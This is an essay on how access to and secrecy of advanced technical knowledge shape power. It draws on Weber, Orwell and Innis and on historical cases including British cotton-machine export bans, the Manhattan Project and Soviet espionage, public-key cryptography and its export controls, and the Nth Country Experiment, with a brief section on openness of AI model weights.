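# Access, secrecy and power: who gains when advanced technical knowledge is shared or withheld

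## What does it mean for access or secrecy to decide who holds power?

Advanced technical knowledge is knowledge of a technology that most people, firms and governments cannot yet make, such as the design of a new weapon, a way to break a cipher, or the methods behind the strongest AI systems. Whoever has it can publish it, sell it, share it with a few allies or keep it secret. Political writers, sociologists and economists have long argued over how these choices affect the distribution of power, and AI companies and their critics now do too. Some argue that wide access shifts advantage to the many people who can then use a technology. Others argue that a technology most people cannot inspect concentrates power in the few who can.

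Both views suggest that openness spreads power and secrecy concentrates it, but they conflict when people can use a technology without being able to understand it. For example, anyone with a phone may be able to question an AI system that nobody outside the company can examine. Power has spread if access decides who holds it, but has become more concentrated if secrecy does.

### Power as an edge over others

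The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives both definitions as examples of power-over, which it contrasts with power-to, the ability to do something. A village that learns to purify its water gains power-to without taking anything from anyone. Technical knowledge is an unusual source of power because the giver keeps it after sharing it, so sharing can increase everyone's power-to at once, though not everyone's power-over.

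In *The Elements of Law*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes reasoned that one person's power hinders the effects of another's, so power comes down to "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers cancel out. Equal access to a technique can preserve, widen or close the gap in power between two states, depending on how much each gains from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large state has a strength of 10 and a small one a strength of 4, and both learn the same new technique. If the technique adds 3 to each, the gap stays at 6. If it doubles each state's strength, the gap grows to 12. If it brings any user up to 15, the gap disappears.

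The phrase "distribution of power" can mislead because it suggests that power is something people own in larger or smaller amounts. The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to this view and held that power is a relation that exists only in action. When a blueprint changes hands, power shifts only if someone can now prevail or resist who could not before.

Sharing or withholding a technology can shift power among four groups. The leading holder is the state, firm or office with the strongest version. Its rivals are close enough behind to build something comparable. Ordinary users can use a working version but could not build one. The public lives with the result, whether or not it uses the technology. The same decision can strengthen some of these groups and weaken others. A company that hides a design from its rivals usually hides it from public inspectors too. Letting millions of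 customers use a product may still give rivals nothing they can copy.

### Know-how, tools and awareness

A person can have know-how, tool access or awareness without having the other two, as with the master key to a block of flats. A locksmith who has read the trade manuals has know-how, the knowledge needed to make or reproduce a technology, and can cut a key that opens every door in a building of this kind. But the locksmith has no key to this particular block and may not know whether it has a master key. A cleaner who borrows a key from the caretaker to open a store cupboard has tool access, the use of a working technology, but will never learn that the same key opens every flat if the caretaker keeps quiet. The tenants can't cut or borrow a master key, but they have read in their leases that the caretaker holds one. This gives them awareness, the knowledge that a capability exists, how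 strong it is and who holds it.

Awareness is in some ways the least of these, but people need it to guard against a capability or demand rules for it. A tenant who knows that the caretaker can get in, for example, can fit a chain to the door or ask for a log of the caretaker's visits.

Law and business often separate the three. A patent publishes an inventor's know-how while restricting who may use it. A company that sells a sealed product gives buyers the tool but keeps the method secret. Describing this separation in AI requires a few terms. An AI model of the kind now in dispute consists of computer code and a very long list of numbers, often billions, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Compute is the computing power used to train and run the model. A frontier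 model is one of the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run.

Software blurs the line between know-how and tools. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Toby Shevlane points out that a model is both information and a tool. OpenAI treated its language model GPT-2 as information, releasing larger and larger versions for download that it could not take back. With the successor, GPT-3, the company kept the weights on its own machines and let people send requests over the internet. Shevlane compares these users to people with a keycard that the building's owner can switch off. Information is much harder to recall. Amazon once deleted books from its customers' Kindles, which was possible only because the software on the devices gave it access, whereas an AI lab has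 no such access to the computers of people who download its models.

OpenAI also published the GPT-3 paper and related papers on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance rises with more data, compute and parameters. It therefore kept tight control of the tool but shared much of the knowledge behind it, and several Chinese groups went on to build similar models. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher whom Shevlane quotes, applied to GPT-3 the saying that the only secret of the nuclear bomb was that it was possible. On that reading, the other groups needed little more than the awareness that such a model could be built. The case is not good evidence for this, because the papers also taught their readers a good deal about method.

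A developer can make a model's weights downloadable and still keep much else closed. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, list source code, training data and documentation among the things a developer can release or withhold. Meta released the weights and architecture of its model LLaMA-2, yet neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, recognises it as open source. The Chinese developer of DeepSeek R1 published its weights and training methods but kept the training data. Smith and colleagues add that even where code and models are open, scarce compute keeps influence with a small set of actors. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that experts credit recent progress to more compute, better algorithms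 and larger, better datasets. A developer can share algorithms by publishing a paper, but publication does not give others the data centres that supply compute.

### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

George Orwell stated the access view in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), which he wrote for the weekly *Tribune* about ten weeks after Hiroshima. He complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons, while almost nobody had asked how difficult the bombs were to manufacture. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

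In Orwell's account, power depends on who can get hold of weapons. The flintlock musket was efficient enough to fight with and simple enough to produce almost anywhere, and Orwell thought this made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could still make it and smugglers could move it easily, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for independence. Later weapons needed heavy industry, and by Orwell's count the number of states able to wage large-scale war fell from five in 1939 to three in 1945, and would probably fall to two.

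Orwell's argument depends on how costly and difficult the bomb is to make, and secrecy plays only a small part in it. He was writing about President Truman's decision to keep certain atomic secrets from the Soviet Union, but he expected the Russians to have the bomb within a few years anyway. He did not think that would help anyone except the Russians. He expected two or three "monstrous super-states", unable to conquer one another and free to threaten everybody else. Even if a government had printed the whole design in a newspaper, his argument implies that only three or four countries would have had the industry to follow it. Publishing a design can therefore concentrate power if few readers have the complements, meaning the money, machines, materials and skilled people needed to use that knowledge.

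Orwell also thought that spreading power could be dangerous. He wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as "a bicycle or an alarm clock", it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state, or thrown the world back into barbarism.

Orwell's essay offers thin evidence for its rule. He picked a few weapons that fit, admitted there would be exceptions, and added the large condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He also expected the bomb to make the outlook for subject peoples even more hopeless, but within twenty years most of the European colonies in Asia and Africa were independent. The rule could still hold if rifles, which stayed cheap, decided the colonial wars, but testing it would require identifying the dominant weapon in a given struggle in advance, and Orwell gave no way to do that.

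### Weber and Innis on guarded knowledge

Orwell wrote about armed peoples and states, while Weber, in *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), wrote about officials and the political masters they serve. He argues that a political master, whether a king, a president or a parliament, faces trained officials as a dilettante faces an expert. Training and daily practice give officials this advantage even if they hide nothing, and they try to increase it by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret.

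Weber distinguished two reasons why officials keep secrets. Some secrecy follows from the work itself, because firms have competitors, states have potentially hostile neighbours, and neither diplomats nor generals can do everything in public. But officials keep far more secret than the work requires, to protect their own position at home. They resist parliamentary investigations because a badly informed parliament is weak. Keeping information from a rival state also keeps it from voters, and Weber noticed that any confrontational stance towards outsiders tends to strengthen the group in charge. It is therefore hard for an observer to tell which motive is at work.

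Weber's examples concern rulers as much as voters. Frederick the Great's decrees to abolish serfdom had no effect because Prussian officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber thought a constitutional king very often has more influence on administration than an absolute one, because public criticism of officials gives the king a second source of information. He also thought that businesspeople know their own field better than officials do, because mistakes cost them money, and that a secret is safer in a company's books than in a ministry's files. His point about secrecy matters for AI because companies hold most of the strongest models.

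Weber argued that being indispensable does not by itself make anyone powerful, or slaves would have ruled every economy that depended on them. He left open whether the power of officials was growing. He also described how rulers set up councils in which one expert keeps another in check, a remedy that does not require general disclosure of what the experts know.

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis applied a similar idea to ancient history. He used the term "monopoly of knowledge" for a small class's control over the means of recording and reading what a society knows. In *Minerva's Owl* (1947), he argued that a complex system of writing becomes the possession of such a class and "tends to support aristocracies". In *The Bias of Communication* (1949), he argued that the calendar helped Egyptian kings to manage the floods of the Nile and establish an absolute monarchy. Royal authority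 declined after about 2540 BC, which he thought was probably around the time priests worked out a better calendar. Priestly organisations in Egypt and Babylonia then held monopolies of knowledge based on hieroglyphic and cuneiform script.

Those monopolies broke down among neighboring peoples, who simplified writing. Semitic peoples in contact with Egypt borrowed its simplest signs and dropped the rest. The Phoenicians reduced writing to twenty-two consonants, and the Greeks added vowels. Innis concluded that nobody in Greece could then build a monopoly by relying on a script that was hard to learn.

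Egyptian hieroglyphs stood in plain view on monuments, but most passers-by could not read them. The priests' monopoly on writing depended on years of training as much as on concealment, so Innis's priests resemble Orwell's industrial states more than Weber's officials. Innis partly blamed the priesthood's resistance to change for the empire's fall to the Assyrians and Persians. On his account, the same closed knowledge kept the priests in power at home and weakened Egypt against its rivals. It is hard to say how much of this was due to writing, because horses, chariots and iron arrived in the same centuries. Innis himself gave them a large role, and he had no way to separate their effects from those of changes in the alphabet.

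### What "determines" would require

To judge whether access or secrecy determines who holds power, we can compare two imagined situations with the same money, machines, skilled people, armies and laws, which differ only in who knows what. If the same parties prevail in both, knowledge did not decide the outcome, however much of it the winners had.

The effect of sharing the design of Orwell's atomic bomb would have depended on who received it. In 1945, most governments could have done nothing with it. The Soviet Union had the industry but lacked the secret, so the design would have made a real difference there, at least until Soviet scientists caught up. Knowledge could therefore decide the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, but not between either of them and Tibet. Innis's alphabet fails the test because it made reading easier to learn, which is more than a change in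 who knew a secret. Weber's constitutional king comes closer to passing, though he had allies among the public as well as better information.

This test is harder to apply because a secret's value can change over time, and because others may gain a withheld capability through independent invention, theft or a rival's release. A secret kept for three years can decide a war and be worthless afterwards. If a rival would have made the same discovery a month later, withholding it preserves the advantage for only that month.

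The smallest case may be the clearest. Suppose the tenants have never heard of the master key, and one morning somebody pins a note about it to the door. Nobody has learned to cut keys or received a copy, and the caretaker can still open every lock. But by evening the tenants have put chains on their doors, so the key alone no longer lets the caretaker in.

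## How long has secrecy kept a powerful technology in few hands?

Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating for more than a century, and later banned exports of textile machines. Even so, an American mill was spinning cotton on the best British system about twenty years after its invention. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. A British intelligence agency discovered the principle behind much of today's internet encryption less than seven years before it was discovered publicly, though the agency kept its earlier discovery secret for much longer.

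### Britain's cotton machines

Parliament began trying to keep industrial skill at home before Britain had a significant cotton industry. An act of 1719 (1718 by the calendar of the time) forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and punished anyone who tried to entice them. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, the main worry then was losing iron founders and watchmakers. There were few reliable textbooks or journals to copy from, so the best way to steal an innovation was to bribe a workman who knew it.

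Cotton became the chief target after the middle of the century. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, used a water wheel to draw out and twist many threads at once, and children could tend it. Parliament responded by banning the export of tools and machines too. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists textile statutes from 1749, 1774, 1781, 1782 and 1786, as well as others covering equipment for metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather.

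The most famous leak came through Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill owned by Jedediah Strutt, once Arkwright's partner. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York posing as a farm worker, carrying no drawings or models. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought several locally made spinning machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and by the end of 1790 a mill at Pawtucket was spinning by water power on Arkwright's system.

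Brown had money, a river and some imperfect machines, but he lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey. This seems to have been the usual problem. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that foreign buyers who had obtained British machines or designs often still needed experienced British workers. Jeremy, in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, likewise found that the spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant artisans. Slater was not the first to reproduce Arkwright's technology abroad. A merchant near Düsseldorf had a copy of an Arkwright mill running by 1784 and named it Cromford, after the original.

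The bans were very hard to enforce. Customs officers had to pick out skilled mechanics among ordinary passengers, and the mechanics could lie. Jeremy tells of Samuel Mearbeck, a Sheffield man who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. Customs men there asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get away. He answered with a line from a satirical poem, to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it, and they laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down. A blog post summarising Jeremy's research, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Britain's consul in Philadelphia tracked offenders energetically, but he once had to carry his reports to a British ship himself to stop American merchants intercepting them.

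British manufacturers disagreed about the bans. Machine makers wanted to sell abroad, and some argued that refusing foreign customers would only push those customers to develop their own machines. In 1824 Parliament let artisans leave freely but kept the ban on exporting machinery, and from 1825 the Board of Trade licensed exceptions. For almost two decades, a mechanic could legally go abroad and build machines whose export was still banned. Jeremy concludes that the policy grew steadily more contradictory and less enforceable until Parliament abandoned it in 1843.

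It is unclear what the bans achieved. According to the economist Joshua Rosenbloom, the United States was a minor producer of cotton textiles in 1800 but the world's second largest by mid-century. Americans also led the development of ring spinning, a later and faster method. Britain was still the largest producer long after its rivals had learned to build the machines, so its lead must have rested on more than the secret. Jeremy thinks the greatest barrier to the spread of the technology was secretiveness within the industry, an old craft habit that persisted in Britain but faded in America. If he is right, mill owners who kept their methods from visitors may have protected British know-how better than the customs service did.

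### The physicists who tried not to publish

The secrecy around the atomic bomb began with scientists who tried to censor themselves. When a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy, a process called fission. If each fission also releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. In early 1939, nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released.

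Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris in February 1939, warning that physicists might need to keep results on chain reactions out of print. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University in New York, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" but later agreed to accept a majority decision. By early April Szilard and his friends had won over leading physicists in Britain and several American laboratories, and had enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted it would work. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them.

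Joliot's group refused to join the pact to keep results secret. They disliked secrecy on principle, and they thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with marginal positions in the Columbia department. Because of a mistaken press release, they believed Americans had already published the same discovery. Szilard had expected Joliot to give way, because a laboratory that publishes alone reveals its results to rivals and learns nothing from them. The French worried more about losing the credit, and perhaps their funding, if they kept quiet while others published.

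On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Specialists learned only this number from the paper, but it prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments that a weapon might be possible, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

Szilard had more success keeping research secret in 1940, when much of Europe was at war. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the result quiet. German physicists made their own measurements of carbon and got the wrong answer, so they turned to heavy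 water, and they never obtained enough of it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of US classification that calls the carbon paper probably the most important one the scientists withheld.

Keeping the American carbon measurement secret was valuable only because the Germans got their own measurement wrong. If they had got it right, secrecy would have gained the Americans a few months at most. Still, by the summer of 1940 a committee of physicists under Gregory Breit was screening every American paper on fission, without any government involvement.

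Wartime censorship kept nuclear know-how out of scientific journals, but the missing papers were themselves a clue that a bomb was being developed. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary note on Flerov, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. His letter may have mattered less than its fame suggests, because Soviet intelligence had already reported much more. Others could also have noticed the gap, since TIME told its readers during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so much new research was secret.

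### What the spies saved Moscow

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded that about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. By October a Soviet agent in London had sent their report to Moscow. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the leading historian of the Soviet bomb explains that nothing came of the report at first because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov came to lead, but made it the country's first priority only after Hiroshima, almost four years after the Soviet government had obtained the central secret.

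The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who moved to the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944. He described implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs through it. He also reported that plutonium nuclei sometimes split on their own, which was new to Soviet scientists because they had no plutonium to test. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design because, as its chief designer told Holloway, the Soviet team was under pressure to build it quickly.

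Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that security staff at Los Alamos tapped phones and opened mail but caught no spies. British police arrested Fuchs in 1950, after the Soviet test.

Estimates of the time that espionage saved run from six months to about three years:

- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs alone saved between six months and two years.
- Flerov said that spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
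- In Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), congressional staff put the gain at 18 months or more.
- Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information.

Neither Flerov nor the committee was a neutral judge. Flerov had his colleagues' reputation to defend, and the committee published in the month after a jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of conspiring to pass secrets to Moscow. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can estimate the effect of the spying well, because the Soviet scientists did not fully trust the material and redid all the work. A CIA book review goes much further than these estimates and calls the 1949 test the direct result of infiltration. That claim is hard to reconcile with the strength of Soviet physics before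 the war. In an unpublished paper of about 1941, two Soviet physicists had already calculated that a bomb would need roughly ten kilograms of uranium, close to the British figure.

The spies probably helped most by steering Soviet scientists away from dead ends. The Americans had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, and Fuchs had worked on the process that proved far better than the others. Even so, the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, because knowing a process was not enough to run a plant. Materials could save as much time as secrets did. In 1945, Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on their first reactor.

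The hydrogen bomb gives a rough comparison with the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a similar one in November 1955. Holloway believes that Soviet physicists found the crucial design themselves. Just before the test, they wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but suspected so from the size of the American explosions. The Soviet Union thus took about three years to catch up without a stolen design, compared with four years for the atomic bomb, when it had one. But by the 1950s it also had the factories and trained people that it had lacked in 1945.

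### What Stalin knew and Congress did not

While Soviet agents were sending reports to Moscow, hardly anyone in the US Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed. In 1944 congressional leaders put $800 million for it into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for, the reporter Catie Edmondson says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator who learned the secret wrote that he had never heard of fission before. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who looked for waste at military sites, repeatedly asked to visit the uranium plant at Oak Ridge but was refused for a long time.

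Harry Truman also asked questions while he was a senator investigating wasteful war spending, and the war secretary told him in effect to trust the department. Even as vice president, Truman did not learn the full details. He received them on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president, as *President Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project* (2009) records.

The secrecy was not total. In a memo, Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, noted that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in closed session. He added that members of Congress had heard a good deal from constituents, many of whom presumably knew somebody who worked at the plants.

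Kurchatov had read the British report on the bomb by the end of 1942. A Soviet intelligence summary from mid-1945 said that the Americans would test a plutonium device on 10 July with an expected force of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was several times stronger than the summary predicted. Stalin seems to have received the summary just before he met Truman at Potsdam, although Holloway cannot be certain of the timing.

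The secrecy therefore worked much better against people who had no spies. Weber had noticed that information kept from a foreign rival is also kept from parliament. In this case the rival's spies got the information anyway, but parliament still did not have it. The officials who ran the project had the kind of power Weber described, because they could spend a very large sum with almost no questions from the people's representatives.

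Even Stalin may not have known of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. Carnegie Quarterly states that Fuchs had reported it, but in the later interview Holloway said he had seen no document showing that Stalin knew. The destruction of Hiroshima appears to have shocked Stalin.

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), a detailed account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the science and described in general terms how the Americans had made uranium and plutonium for bombs, but left out how the bombs worked. Smyth wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. The report also showed the project's scientists how much they could now say in public. Soviet publishers quickly brought out a translation. Meanwhile, American officials had cut a sentence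 about a problem in the plutonium reactors from the second American edition, so anyone who compared the two American editions could see what the officials were worried about.

### What four years of monopoly were worth

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949 and gave Washington less influence over Moscow than either side had expected. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly, and Fuchs had told Moscow how few there were. Stalin decided that this was not enough to threaten a country as large as his and took a hard line over Berlin and eastern Europe. Holloway found that the American government never worked out a clear plan for using the bomb to win concessions. Stalin did not behave like someone who felt outmatched, though the monopoly may have restrained him in ways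 that left no trace in the archives.

The secret also misled the people who kept it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, knew more about it than anyone, and in autumn 1945 his public estimates of how long another country would need ranged from five years to twenty. Physicists with less access mostly said five or six. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin finds that the forecasters with the most secret information tended to be the least accurate, and that the less informed were closer, though they also guessed too high. Part of the reason was that Groves had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium and assumed that uranium was rare, when hardly anyone had looked for it. He also seems not to have allowed for spies.

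### A cipher discovered twice

Public-key cryptography is a better test of independent discovery because nobody stole the idea. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Governments could send keys by courier, but strangers had no practical way to share one.

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In an internal report of January 1970, he argued that a sender and receiver need not share a secret. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis could not find the mathematics to make this work. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found it in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson soon devised a way for two people to agree on a key while others listened.

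The method relies on multiplying two prime numbers being easy and recovering them from the product being hard. In a toy example, using the form that later became standard, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender cubes it (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

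The 7 is the private key. To find it, one subtracts 1 from each prime, multiplies the results (2 × 10 = 20) and looks for a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can do this. Mathematicians in the 1970s knew no way to find the primes within a lifetime if their product was hundreds of digits long.

GCHQ shared the idea with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, but appears to have done little with it. Computers were slow, and a government that already employed couriers had no urgent need for it. Then other people, who didn't know about the work at GCHQ, thought of it too. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, worked out a related method in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard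 Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, which became known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Ellis's idea stayed secret for less than seven years, and Cocks's method for about four. The fact that GCHQ had discovered them first stayed secret for nearly twenty-eight years, but once the idea and method were public, that secrecy affected only who got the credit.

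The publication of public-key cryptography gave ordinary people a way to keep secrets from strangers, companies and governments without any prior arrangement. When someone types a card number into a web page, the browser and the shop's server can agree on a key without any earlier contact. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody has altered it. Thousands of researchers could look for flaws in the published methods, and users had some reason to trust the ones that researchers had failed to break. The same mathematics was of no use to the public, and very little use to GCHQ, while the agency kept it secret. Anyone could read how RSA worked, but US companies needed a licence to use it until 2000 because MIT held an American patent.

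### How the export controls fell

The mathematics of encryption was already public, but the US government could still restrict the software. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. American companies sold weakened versions abroad, typically with keys 40 binary digits long, which allowed about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student found one of these keys in eight days using idle computers.

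Others got around the rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP in 1991 to put public-key encryption on personal computers, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT's press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally post overseas, although a disk with the same text needed a licence. British mechanics had a similar loophole between 1824 and 1843.

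Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, sued the government. According to Mark and Scher, he argued that the rules left him "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or to publish it, and so restrained his speech in advance. A district court agreed with him in 1996. An appeals panel also agreed in 1999, at least for source code, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before it could. Mark and Scher stress that the case therefore set no binding precedent.

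President Clinton had moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 his administration allowed the export of most commercial encryption products, and of source code that was already public, to most countries. The lawsuits probably helped, but software companies also complained that foreign competitors could read the same published papers and sell strong encryption to customers that American firms had to turn away. The controls also did lasting harm at home. As late as 2015, researchers found that they could trick some web browsers into using the weak keys designed for export.

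### Which routes carry what

Secrets have escaped by several routes, and what gets through depends on the route. Migrants such as Slater carry tacit knowledge, which is why he could succeed without written plans after Brown's machines had failed. Spies are better at carrying numbers, drawings and warnings, but recipients still have to work out how to use them. Guarding a secret cannot stop others from discovering it independently, and that possibility leaves the original holder unsure whether the secret is still worth anything.

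Inspecting a product works well when it is simple and survives the inspection. A good mechanic could learn a lot from a smuggled spinning frame. A bomb destroys itself, so after the American tests of 1954 Soviet aircraft could only collect radioactive dust. Holloway says Soviet scientists could tell from the dust that the Americans had a hydrogen bomb but could not work out its design. Silence of the kind Flerov noticed reveals only that somebody has something to hide.

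These cases are famous partly because the secrets came out. Secrets that held are harder to list, and the average secret may last much longer than these did. If GCHQ had said nothing in 1997, textbooks would still credit public-key cryptography to the Americans alone. The bomb project may have stayed secret from Germany, the country it was most meant to be hidden from. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found surprisingly little published on the question and warned that Germany's failure to build a bomb proves little about what the Germans knew. Better evidence comes from the captured German physicists whom the British secretly recorded in August 1945. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

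Some leaks are missing from the record too. The Los Alamos laboratory's own paper *Oscar Seborer* is about a fourth Soviet spy there, whom historians identified only in 2019. By contrast, the Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire, the burning liquid their ships sprayed at enemies from the seventh century, so well that nobody today knows for certain what was in it.

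## Who can use advanced knowledge once it is public?

If someone found the recipe for Greek fire, they would still need much more before they could burn a ship with it. They would have to read medieval Greek, know some chemistry, and obtain the ingredients and a pump. They would also have to find out by trial, perhaps with injuries, what Byzantine crews learned on the job and never wrote down.

The ingredients and the pump are complements, which somebody with money can often buy. A nuclear weapon requires many complements. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, chemists, computing power, a test site and an institution able to manage a large construction project, and says the list is incomplete. The crew's skill is tacit knowledge, like the skill that Slater brought to Pawtucket. Knowledge of Greek and chemistry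 is absorptive capacity, the prior skill that someone needs to take in new knowledge. A country may need a generation of schooling to build it.

Orwell's argument about the bomb implied that publication mainly helps readers who already have the complements, and the same goes for skill and schooling.

### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out how much of a bomb designer's knowledge was already public. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" for an imaginary country. Analysts called such a country the Nth because, after France tested a bomb in 1960, they could no longer say which country would be next or how many would follow. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

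The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records of the Nth Country Experiment, in which three physicists tried to design a nuclear weapon without access to secret material. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no one's reaction could give away an answer. The weapon had to be powerful enough that owning a few would give a small country more influence abroad. Under American law, whatever the physicists worked out from library books became secret as soon as they wrote it down.

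The laboratory expected the job to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966 and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. They then toured government offices giving classified briefings in the style of a television news programme. The State Department called the design "workable" in a notice for one briefing. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told the pair that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

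Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, doubts that the bomb would have been as powerful as intended. Government censors blacked out the passages that would settle the question. In the surviving text of an internal critique, two Livermore scientists wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected force of the explosion was unwarranted. The public knows Frank's verdict only from Dobson's memory, decades later, and "order of magnitude" covers a wide range. Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, when the project was aiming for a dozen or so. However, Frank had seen the full evaluation, and he called the experiment a success in a classified briefing. The design would probably have exploded with some force, but nobody outside the government can say how much.

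The design had taken three person-years, but even a perfect one would still have had to be built. An appendix to the report estimated that the imaginary country's main expense would be plutonium. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the pay of several hundred people.

The three were also unusual readers. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They worked inside a weapons laboratory, used its library, and knew that a bomb could be built, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known. The experiment is good evidence that by the mid-1960s very able people could use the open literature to get most of the way to a first design, but it is much weaker evidence about what a country with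 few physicists of that standard could do.

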